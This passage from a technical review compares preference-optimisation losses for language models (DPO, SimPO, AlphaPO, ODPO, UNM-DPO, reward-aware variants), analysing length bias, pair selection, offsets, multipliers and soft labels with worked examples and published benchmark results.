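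The effect of extra supervised fine-tuning before DPO varied by model family. Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds of sampling and DPO either directly on an instruction-tuned model or after an extra stage of supervised fine-tuning. With the extra stage, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B (from 45.3% to 44.9%) but fell from 18.4% to 12.6% for Mistral 7B. The extra stage changed both the starting policy and the first reference model, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

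The reference model doesn't need much fine-tuning data. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of about 208,000 conversations before preference training. With about 10% of the conversations, every method they tested reached at least 95% of its full-data score. They also found that losses with a reference model were less likely to degrade under poor settings than losses without one, but with the best settings they did no better.

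### Why summed log-ratios favour length

A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a small change per token has a larger effect on a long response. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.05. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, their log-ratios rise by 15 and 5. At β = 0.1 the reward gap grows by 1, although the policy has learned nothing about what makes the chosen response better. If the chosen response were the shorter one, the same change would shrink the gap. In practice the chosen response is often the longer one, as in Fisch and colleagues' summarisation data, so DPO can reduce its loss by favouring text typical of long answers.

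Tsai and colleagues found that over three rounds, the average response grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. Length hardly changed in their offline DPO runs on fixed pairs, which ended at 2,173 and 1,465 characters. The loss alone therefore doesn't explain the growth. Repeated sampling and GPT-4o ratings that didn't control for length probably both contributed.

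Dividing by the number of tokens removes the advantage. In the example, both averages rise by 0.05 and the gap stays the same. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, does this and also drops the reference model. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

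where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and γ is a fixed margin by which the chosen response should win. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −180, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −60. The chosen response is far less likely as a whole but more likely per token, at −0.9 against −1.2. With β = 2 the gap is 0.6. With γ = 1, the value inside the sigmoid is −0.4 and the gradient weight is 0.60, so the pair keeps pushing although the chosen response is already ahead.

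Wu and colleagues interpret SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, one that gives every token the same probability. This explains the missing reference term but not the margin, γ, because a uniform model gives both responses the same average log-probability per token, so the difference is zero. The margin is a separate addition that makes tuning harder. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes β and γ as difficult to set and proposes replacing them with one setting that developers can read off the distribution of reward gaps before training. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' searches, SimPO's best β was between 0.5 and 2 for summarisation and general instructions but 20 for mathematics.

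Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the response's token count. If both responses have $T$ tokens, this is the same as plain DPO with β divided by $T$, so it needs a much larger β. Olmo 3 uses this form, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists β = 5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, which is equivalent to β = 0.025 in plain DPO when both responses have 200 tokens. The averaged log-ratio is no longer the reward in DPO's derivation, so the equivalence with RLHF does not carry over.

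### The shape of the reward

SimPO's reward is the logarithm of the average probability per token, $\bar p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, multiplied by β. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, replace the logarithm with a family of curves:

$$r_\alpha = \beta\,\frac{1 - \bar p^{\,-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As α approaches 0, the reward becomes SimPO's. At α = −1 it is linear in $\bar p$, and at α = 1 it falls steeply as $\bar p$ approaches 0. For a chosen response with $\bar p = 0.5$ and a rejected one with $\bar p = 0.25$, the gap between their rewards is 0.25β at α = −1, 0.69β at α = 0 and 2β at α = 1. The slope with respect to $\log \bar p$ is $\beta \bar p^{\,-\alpha}$, so at α = 1 it is twice as large for the rejected response as for the chosen one. But a larger gap also reduces the gradient weight sooner, which works against the steeper slope, so the size of the update does not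 simply rise or fall with α. Gupta and colleagues use α to control how far the chosen response's probability falls during training.

The AlphaPO paper reports relative improvements of 7% to 10% over SimPO, and 15% to 50% over DPO, on AlpacaEval with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues later tested the same reward on mathematics problems with two Qwen2.5 models. AlphaPO averaged 29.5% at 7 billion parameters and 31.6% at 14 billion, slightly above SimPO (28.9% and 31.5%) but below DPO (30.2% and 32.8%). The mathematics results don't contradict the AlpacaEval results, but AlphaPO's advantage over a tuned DPO baseline seems to depend on the task.

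### Variants after equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same training procedure for eight losses and searched for good settings for each. Four are pairwise, meaning they depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise, meaning they push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

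| Loss | Type | Llama 3B, best run | Llama 8B, best run | Llama 8B, mean of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.43% | 26.82% | 26.16% |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.24% | 28.18% | 27.07% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.56% | 27.65% | 26.99% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.67% | 28.25% | 25.67% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.36% | 23.15% | 22.52% |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.33% | 23.21% | 22.51% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.62% | 23.19% | 22.75% |
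| ASFT | pointwise | 10.63% | 20.82% | 20.26% |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, the two types of loss differed clearly, but the ranking of the pairwise losses means little. ORPO, which compares odds instead of log-ratios, had the best single run of the four pairwise losses but the lowest mean over its three best runs. The two types also differed with Mistral 7B and with the larger Qwen model on mathematics. On easy summarisation and with the 3-billion-parameter model, the losses were nearly tied.

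Their explanation is that pointwise losses also train the model to correct the average score of all responses to a prompt, which has no bearing on which response is better. A model with limited capacity then has less capacity left for ranking hard pairs. In a toy experiment, the difference appeared for networks of intermediate size and disappeared for the largest ones, which fits this account.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each. No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored 53.9%, but the difference did not pass the strict threshold Li used to correct for testing many variants. With five runs each and a standard deviation of 2.3 points for DPO, the test could miss a real gain of a few points. ORPO also includes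 a supervised term, and supervised fine-tuning alone beat DPO at this size, so any real gain may come from that term.

Li used the same settings for all the methods instead of tuning each one, which was probably unfair to SimPO. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO. At those values, the chosen response's tokens must be on average $e^5$, or about 150, times as likely as the rejected one's to reach the margin. The gradient weight therefore stays near 0.6 for almost every pair, much like the constant weight that made Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood baseline degenerate. However, with the same β and γ, SimPO ranked first among the methods Li tested at 7 billion parameters, where training updated only a small set of added weights. A ranking at one model size and one setting is therefore weak evidence about the losses themselves.

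Small evaluations also add noise. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a fixed-margin variant won 52.2% of comparisons against DPO on 224 prompts, with an uncertainty interval from 45.8% to 58.7%.

### Which pairs to train on

Developers can use ratings to discard pairs whose responses are too similar in quality. Tsai and colleagues tested this in their study of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a method that aims for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In practice, they implemented DNO as rounds of sampling responses, rating them and training with DPO. GPT-4o rated the responses from 0 to 6, and the researchers varied the minimum rating difference a pair needed to be included in training.

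| Minimum difference | Pairs selected | Mean rating of rejected responses | Win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The length-corrected win rate changed by only 2.4 points as the number of pairs fell by a factor of 82, from 148,764 to 1,815 (about 57 batches). The untrained model scored 31.7%, so the smaller set improved it about as much as the larger one. The simplest interpretation is that a few very clear pairs can replace many ambiguous ones.

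The sweep does not isolate the effect of the rating difference, however. Raising the minimum also reduced the number of updates, made the rejected responses worse and changed the share of pairs won by GPT-4o's own response. Each result comes from one run, and the standard error of an uncorrected win rate in this evaluation is up to 1.9 points. All five runs also scored below the 43.9% of the reference run for the study's other ablations, which used different code, so something in the pipeline mattered more than the rating difference.

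Varying the number of sampled responses per prompt from 1 to 7 changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points, again with large differences in the number of pairs. The ablations that lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points, such as removing GPT-4o's responses, look less decisive without the length correction. Without it, removing those responses lowered the win rate against GPT-4o by 0.9 points and raised it against the older GPT-4 by 1.9. The full procedure also produced the longest responses in that comparison, averaging 5,324 characters, so its advantage depends on how well the correction works for such long text.

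*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also supports selecting data over simply using more of it. It kept the DPO procedure fixed and varied the data, and a smaller mixture chosen with reward scores beat larger individual data sets.

### Preferences close to certainty

Selecting only clear-cut pairs may have a drawback, because the Bradley–Terry model is most sensitive when preferences are nearly certain. Under this model, the odds that A beats B equal the odds that A beats C multiplied by the odds that C beats B. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows how a small change in one preference can reverse or create another when preferences are this strong. In the paper's example, C beats B only 2% of the time, and the data contain no comparison of A with B.

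| A beats C | C beats B | Implied: A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 2% | 50.1% |
| 99% | 2% | 66.9% |
| 99.99% | 2% | 99.5% |

(The paper prints 0.96 for the last case, but its formula gives 0.995.) A change of two percentage points in the first column moves the prediction from even odds to near certainty, because it requires the reward gap between A and C to grow from 3.9 to 9.2. Both gaps fit a label marking A as the winner, with losses of 0.02 and 0.0001. Since the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, the learning rate, β and training length determine the final gap and therefore the prediction for A against B.

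Such extreme sensitivity occurs only in a small region. If the two known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the implied probability would change more than twice as fast as the first in 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. But training on pairs with a single label pushes the model towards that region.

Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether small changes in the data can abruptly change a model's preferences. They used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on stated preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. In the data, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. The researchers varied how often the second beat the third and left out comparisons of the first with the third. The model's preferences jumped from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some jumps occurred where the theory does not predict them, and the researchers tentatively attribute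 these to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimisation. The experiment confirms that DPO can be this sensitive to the data, but only partly supports Bradley–Terry as the cause.

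## Where a score can enter the DPO loss

Tsai and colleagues used ratings only to decide which pairs to train on. A rating, or any other score for how much better one response is than the other, can also go into the loss. It can multiply a pair's loss, offset the reward gap, set a soft label, or rescale β for that pair. Each use changes the update differently, and some also change the reward gap at which the pair's gradient reaches zero.

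### Formulas and resting points

The table gives the loss for one pair with reward gap $m$. The last two columns give the value of $m$ that minimizes the loss. The first of these is for a pair that annotators judge many times, where one response wins with probability $p$, and the second is for a pair with a single label. Logit $p$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Use of the score | Loss | Gradient weight | Lowest point, many labels | Lowest point, one label |
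|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | −log σ(m) | σ(−m) | logit p | infinite |
| Choosing pairs | −log σ(m) or 0 | σ(−m) or 0 | logit p | infinite |
| Multiplier w | −w log σ(m) | w σ(−m) | logit p | infinite |
| Offset Δ | −log σ(m − Δ) | σ(Δ − m) | Δ + logit p | infinite |
| Soft label q | −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m) | q − σ(m) | logit q | logit q |
| Scale κ on β | −log σ(κm) | κ σ(−κm) | (logit p)/κ | infinite |

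To derive the plain DPO entry, call the responses A and B and let $m$ be A's implicit reward minus B's. If A wins with probability $p$, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m) - p$, which is zero at $m = \text{logit}\,p$. In the earlier example of an 80% majority, this is $m = 1.39$.

A multiplier that is the same whichever response wins scales the whole slope, so the slope is still zero at the same gap. Choosing which pairs to train on is the special case in which every multiplier is 0 or 1. If the multiplier depends on which response wins, the slope is zero at a gap of $\text{logit}\,p + \log(w_A/w_B)$, where $p$ is the probability that A wins, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the multipliers when A and B win. Suppose four annotators call A slightly better, with a multiplier of 1, and a fifth calls B much better, with a multiplier of 3.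 The gap then settles at log(4/3) = 0.29, compared with 1.39 if the multipliers were equal.

An offset with a fixed sign for the pair, meaning that A should lead by Δ whoever wins the vote, shifts the resting point by Δ. A vote for A then has the loss $-\log\sigma(m-\Delta)$ and a vote for B has $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$. This replaces $m$ with $m-\Delta$ in the earlier average loss, so the minimum is at $m = \Delta + \text{logit}\,p$. With Δ = 1 and $p$ = 0.8, the gap settles at 2.39. If the winner of each vote should lead by Δ instead, the gap settles at 2.15 for the same Δ and $p$, and stays at 0 for an evenly split pair.

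A signed offset can count the same information twice. If A's true reward is higher by $g$ and the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, logit $p$ already equals $g$. Adding an offset of $g$ then moves the gap to $2g$, the same gap RLHF would produce with half the β.

A soft label $q$ replaces the votes, so the slope of the loss with respect to the gap $m$ is $\sigma(m) - q$, and the loss is smallest at $m = \operatorname{logit}(q)$. Multiplying $m$ by a scale $\kappa$ moves this minimum to $\operatorname{logit}(q)/\kappa$, because the loss then depends only on the product $\kappa m$.

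Plain DPO has no finite optimum for a pair with a single label, and multiplying the loss, rescaling the gap or adding a finite offset doesn't change that. Of the uses in the table, only the soft label sets a finite target, as IPO and reward model distillation do. With one label per pair, the other uses mainly affect how quickly the pair's gap grows and how long the pair keeps influencing the shared parameters.

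### How the weights change during training

Suppose a pair has a score of 2. The score can enter the loss as a multiplier of 2, an offset of 2, a soft label of σ(2) = 0.88 or a scale of 2. Each choice gives the following gradient weights as the reward gap grows.

| Use | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| Multiplier 2 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.036 |
| Offset 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
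| Soft label 0.88 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Scale 2 | 1.00 | 0.036 | 0.0007 |

The multiplier doubles the weight at every gap. The scale also doubles it at first, but the weight then drops sharply because the loss counts a gap of 2 as 4. The soft label starts with a smaller weight than plain DPO, and its weight turns negative beyond a gap of 2, so the update narrows the gap.

An offset changes the initial weight from 0.5 to σ(Δ). A positive offset can at most double it, since σ never exceeds 1, but a negative offset can reduce it almost to zero (0.05 at Δ = −3). The effect of a positive offset grows later in training. Once the gap is well above Δ, the offset multiplies the plain DPO weight by about $e^{\Delta}$.

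The effect of an offset depends on β. An offset of 2 corresponds to a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1 and 2,000 at β = 0.001. With a very small β, the reward gap may never come near the offset, in which case the pair's weight stays close to σ(Δ) for the whole run.

### DPO with an offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, introduced the best-known version of the offset, ODPO. They start from a standard account of the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge perceives each response's reward with some random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, their difference follows a logistic distribution. The probability that the chosen response seems better is then exactly σ(m), and the probability that it seems better by more than Δ is

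$$P(R_w - R_l > \Delta) = \sigma(m - \Delta)$$

where $R_w$ and $R_l$ are the perceived rewards. At a reward gap of 1, the chosen response seems better 73% of the time, better by more than 1 half of the time, and better by more than 2 only 27% of the time. ODPO maximises the probability of the required lead instead of the probability of any lead. (The paper gives the variance of the logistic distribution as 1, but 1 is its scale. The variance is π²/3, and the formula is unaffected.)

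The offset is an increasing function $f$ of the difference between the two responses' scores, multiplied by a constant α:

$$\Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

In the main experiments α is 1 and $f$ is the logarithm. This choice matters more than the paper's description suggests, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. With $d$ for the score difference, the loss simplifies to

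$$-\log\sigma(m - \log d) = \log\big(1 + d\,e^{-m}\big)$$

and the weight at the start of training is $d/(1+d)$. Pairs with a difference below 1 therefore get less weight than in plain DPO, and nearly tied pairs get almost none.

In their sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues reused Rafailov and colleagues' film-review task with GPT-2-large. A classifier gave negative text a reward between 0 and 0.5 and positive text a reward between 1.5 and 2. The rewards of two texts with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, so their initial weight is at most 0.33. Two positive reviews whose rewards differ by 0.04 get an offset of −3.2 and a weight of 0.04. The rewards of texts with opposite sentiment differ by 1 to 2, which gives a weight between 0.5 and 0.67. In this experiment, ODPO mostly removed the influence of near-ties, although it was described as requiring a larger lead for clear preferences.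 The paper's link between ODPO and the softmax margin, an older training method, also fails when offsets are negative, because the softmax margin's cost term cannot be negative.

The researchers trained ODPO and DPO with 14 values of β and compared them on the Pareto front, which contains each run that no other run beat on both reward (higher is better) and KL divergence (lower is better). ODPO produced 100%, 66% and 100% of the points on the front with 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 preference pairs. They repeated the test with the 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, training it to avoid toxic text after prompts chosen to provoke it. ODPO produced all the points on the front with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, and 57% with 10,000. On the two smaller sets, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. The percentages show which method was ahead but not by how much, and a front may have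 only a few points.

The summarisation test used people's ratings of Reddit summaries on a seven-point scale. The smallest difference between two unequal ratings is 1, which gives an offset of 0, so no pair had a negative offset. GPT-4 compared summaries from 6-billion-parameter models with human-written ones on 100 posts. ODPO's average win rate was higher than DPO's at all five sampling temperatures, and Amini and colleagues report a significant difference at temperatures 0 and 0.5. But in direct comparisons, ODPO beat DPO 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. With 100 posts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly above chance.

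Two ablations on film reviews fit the view that much of the benefit comes from giving near-ties less weight. With the logarithm of the score difference, ODPO reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, but with the raw difference, which is never negative, it needed a KL divergence of about 1 for the same reward. The difference between the logarithms of the two rewards gave results in between. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased both the reward and the drift from the reference model. The paper has no baseline that simply drops near-ties or gives them a small multiplier, so its results can't separate the effect of the offset from the effect of filtering near-ties.

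### Offset or multiplier

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared an offset with a multiplier on the same data. Three to five annotators judged each pair as slightly better, better or much better, which the researchers coded as strengths of 1, 2 and 3. They used the three most similar judgements for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these differed widely, and excluded pairs without a clear winner. This left 6,766 training pairs. They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, with the strength as an offset, and with the strength as a multiplier.

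RewardBench measures how often a reward model rates the better of two responses higher, across chat, safety and reasoning tasks. The table gives the overall scores for reward models trained directly on the preferences and for models first trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | Trained directly | After helpfulness training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Offset | 91.5 | 93.0 |
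| Multiplier | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The helpfulness model alone scored 93.0, so only the multiplier improved on it. The differences are small, and the researchers used RewardBench to choose among saved checkpoints. For models trained directly, the multiplier's gain came from hard chat comparisons and safety. Its reasoning score was 1.9 points lower than with the plain loss.

Wang and colleagues explain the result by comparing the losses for different predicted reward gaps. The table below repeats their losses and adds the gradient weights.

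| Predicted gap | Strength | Loss with offset | Loss with multiplier | Weight with offset | Weight with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.13 | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 3 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 1 | 4.02 | 3.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
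| −3 | 3 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

They object that the offset gives a loss of 2.13 to a strong pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 1, and suggest that this could push the model away from correct predictions. The offset loss always falls as the gap widens, so it can't have this effect on the pair itself. Any harm would have to come through the shared parameters, if training on such pairs makes the model's predictions worse on others.

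The weights suggest a simpler explanation. When the model ranks a pair badly wrong, the offset gives a slight preference almost the same weight as a strong one (0.98 against 1.00), because both are close to the maximum of 1. The multiplier gives the strong pair three times the weight of the slight one. Wang and colleagues add that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, so a multiplier also reduces the share of the update that comes from wrong labels. In their filtering ablation, putting back the pairs with widely differing judgements lowered the best multiplier model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, which supports the concern about unreliable labels.

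The advantage did not carry over to language models trained with DPO. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the same pairs with all three versions of the loss.

| Loss | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO with offset | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO with multiplier | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

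The three DPO models are within 0.7 points of one another on AlpacaEval, where the standard error is about 1.7, and within 0.3 points on Arena Hard, where the confidence intervals extend almost 3 points either way. The small β may be one reason the scores are so close. The hyperparameter search selected a β of 0.001 for both the offset and the multiplier. At that value, the log-ratios of the two responses would have to differ by 1,000 to produce a reward gap of 1. The weights under the offset therefore probably stayed near 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the three preference strengths, so a strong preference counted only 1.3 times as much as a slight one. This doesn't explain the multiplier's lack of effect, since the multiplier gave strong preferences three times the weight of slight ones.

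### Stated strengths and the noise in each prompt

The Gumbel argument gives the probability that one response leads by more than a threshold. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, which itself proposes offset losses, points out that such losses are not likelihoods of the strength labels annotators report. With Δ = 1 and two equally good responses, each response has a 27% chance of leading by more than 1. In the remaining 46% of cases, neither leads by that much, so the two probabilities do not cover all possible labels.

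*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* also explains that an exact model would need boundaries between the strength categories. Suppose annotators say "slightly better" when the perceived lead is between 0 and 1, "better" when it is between 1 and 2, and "much better" when it is above 2. The probability of the label "slightly better" is then highest at a reward gap of 0.5 and falls on either side. A slight preference would therefore be evidence against a large gap, but an offset loss pushes every gap upwards without limit. Only the top category, which has no upper boundary, gives a loss of the offset form. The Gumbel argument alone therefore can't justify offsets for data with graded labels, though they may still be useful for training.

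The paper's method, UNM-DPO, combines an offset with a scale on β. Some prompts are vague or hard to judge, and the same reward gap then produces less consistent labels. UNM-DPO gives each prompt $x$ a noise scale $u(x)$ and tests two places for it:

$$\frac{m}{u(x)} - \Delta \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{m - \Delta}{u(x)}$$

Either expression replaces $m$ inside the log-sigmoid. If the offset is outside the fraction, noisier prompts need a larger reward gap for the expression to reach zero. If the offset is inside, the required gap is Δ for every prompt, and the noise scale only changes how sharply the loss responds near that gap.

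To learn the noise scale, the researchers divided the prompts into five groups and trained five pilot policies, each on four of the groups. They took each pair's reward gap from the pilot that had not seen its prompt. They then trained a small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt, within limits of 0.5 and 2. If the pilots' reward gaps tend to fall short of the offset on a certain kind of prompt, the fitted scale tends to be larger, which softens the loss on those prompts. The researchers then froze the network and trained the final policy.

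It is doubtful that this scale measures annotator noise, as the researchers acknowledge. The reward gap and scale of a single comparison can change together without changing the value inside the sigmoid. In HelpSteer3, the main data set, 22,112 of 22,756 prompts have only one distinct pair of responses, and only 12 meet the paper's condition for separating the gap from the scale. The learned scale may just as well reflect difficult tasks or errors in the pilots.

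The paper is one of the few to compare several uses of a score on the same data. A reward model compared each policy's responses to 800 prompts with those of a plain DPO policy. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the paper also reports length-corrected win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Method | Llama 1B against DPO | Llama 8B against DPO | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval |
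|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| ODPO, offset of 0.75 × strength | 51.4% | 52.8% | 17.3% |
| Offset equal to strength | 50.6% | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Soft label from strength (MMPO) | 49.1% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| UNM-DPO, offset outside the fraction | 56.9% | 53.3% | 15.8% |
| UNM-DPO, offset inside | 55.9% | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Offset and length normalisation, constant scale | not run | 56.6% | 17.8% |
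| UNM-DPO, offset inside, length-normalised | 61.5% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

The intervals for the win rates against DPO extend about 3.4 points either way. An offset alone gave at most a small gain. The soft label did no better than DPO at 1 billion parameters and worse at 8 billion. The researchers set the label to σ(2.2 × strength) with β = 0.05, so matching it required a log-ratio difference of 44 for even a slight preference and 132 for a strong one. Those targets were far too high to reach, so the experiment is a weak test of soft labels with moderate targets.

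The combination of length normalisation, offset and learned scale did best. The learned scale seems to help, because the policy trained with all three won 57.7% of direct comparisons with the version that had a constant scale. However, all the main results come from one training seed, and the published search over settings does not include plain DPO. The pilots add five training runs before the final one.

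The researchers also checked whether strength labels predict reliability. They set one annotator aside, took the pairs on which all the others agreed on the winner, and measured how often the remaining annotator agreed too. Agreement was 96.4% when the others' average strength was at most 1.5, and 100% above that. Slight preferences are therefore somewhat less reliable, as Wang and colleagues assumed, but these figures cover only pairs on which the other annotators were unanimous. They also can't show whether a strong label reflects a larger difference in quality or just a less noisy judgement, and an offset and a scale respond differently to the two.

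### Scores as targets for the reward gap

A frame developed at NVIDIA puts plain DPO and several of its variants on one axis. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, start from an explicit reward model $r^\star$ and train the policy so that its reward gap matches a multiple of the reward model's gap:

$$\mathbb{D}\big[\,m \;\|\; g\,\big], \qquad g = \eta\,\big(r^\star(x, y_w) - r^\star(x, y_l)\big)$$

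Here $g$ is the target gap, η sets its scale, and $\mathbb{D}$ is a measure of distance. If $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared difference, a constant target gives IPO and a target that varies with the reward model's scores gives reward model distillation. Another choice of $\mathbb{D}$ converts both gaps into win probabilities, σ(m) and σ(g), and takes the KL divergence between them. Apart from a constant, this is the soft-label loss with $q = \sigma(g)$.

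In this framework, plain DPO is the KL version with an infinite target gap, since a soft label of 1 corresponds to $g = \infty$. A fixed soft label below 1, as in the variant cDPO, gives a finite target gap. Offsets do not fit the framework exactly. Sun and colleagues can include SimPO only with its margin set to zero, and an ordinary offset loss for a single label has an infinite target gap whatever the offset.

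Both losses push the gap $m$ toward the target $g$, the squared loss with a strength of $g - m$ and the KL loss with a strength of $\sigma(g) - \sigma(m)$. For a target of 5, the strength of the squared loss falls from 5 at a gap of 0 to 2 at a gap of 3, while that of the KL loss falls from 0.49 to 0.04. Once the target is large enough, its exact value hardly affects the KL loss, which then behaves much like plain DPO.

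To compare the losses, the researchers treated one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, as the true judge. It scored responses to 120,000 prompts, and each training pair consisted of the highest-scoring response and another chosen at random. The same model then judged the trained models. This removes label noise and any mismatch between training and evaluation, so the offline methods that use scores trained on the true scores. The table shows win rates against the fine-tuned starting model on chat prompts like those in training and on AlpacaEval prompts.

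| Training | Llama 8B, chat | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 70B, chat | Llama 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, plain DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| Offline, SimPO | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| Offline, KL loss with scores | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Offline, squared loss with scores | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| Online, KL loss with scores | 78.6% | 77.9% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
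| Online, squared loss with scores | 77.9% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| Online, KL loss, learned reward model | 57.3% | 58.5% | 52.9% | 52.2% |

Exact scores did not help offline training. The KL loss performed about as well as plain DPO, which used only the winner of each pair, and the squared loss did clearly worse. Part of the reason may be that the search for η went up to 100. At that value, a score difference of 0.1 gives a soft label above 0.9999, which is practically plain DPO. Fisch and colleagues used the same kind of squared loss for distillation and beat DPO, but they had deliberately biased the choice of training pairs. Scores may help more when they correct a flaw in the data than when they add detail to clean labels.

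Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to four made no clear difference offline, but training online helped. With the squared loss, the online version is mathematically the same as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others. Several 70-billion-parameter online runs with the squared loss crashed, while the KL version remained stable and reached a higher reward with less drift from the reference model.

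Repeating the procedure helped even more. After each round, the researchers used the new policy as the reference model, and for offline training they also generated new pairs from it. Over three rounds of offline training with the KL loss, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts rose from 79.3% to 92.2%. Online training raised it from 85.5% to 93.8%. Repeating plain DPO also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate, from 68.6% to 84.5%, so the new pairs probably account for most of the improvement.

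The last row of the table shows how much the quality of the score matters. When the researchers replaced the true judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, online training barely improved on the starting model. The learned reward kept rising during training while the true judge's reward fell. A policy trained offline on the judge's binary labels did much better than one trained online on a poor approximation of the judge's scores.

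### Scores taken from the current policy

A score can also come from the model being trained. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu et al., 2025) introduces γ-PO, which derives each pair's offset from its current reward gap. In every batch, γ-PO raises the offset for pairs with a large gap and lowers it for pairs with a small one, while a penalty keeps the offsets close to equal. The reasoning is that a small gap signals an ambiguous pair whose label may be wrong.

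The main experiments add these offsets to SimPO. For Qwen2.5 7B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 34.1% to 39.0%, though the uncorrected rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. For Mistral 7B, the Arena Hard score rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. In the UNM-DPO paper's reruns, DPO with γ-PO beat plain DPO in 54.6% of comparisons at 1 billion parameters and 49.8% at 8 billion, so the benefit is not consistent.

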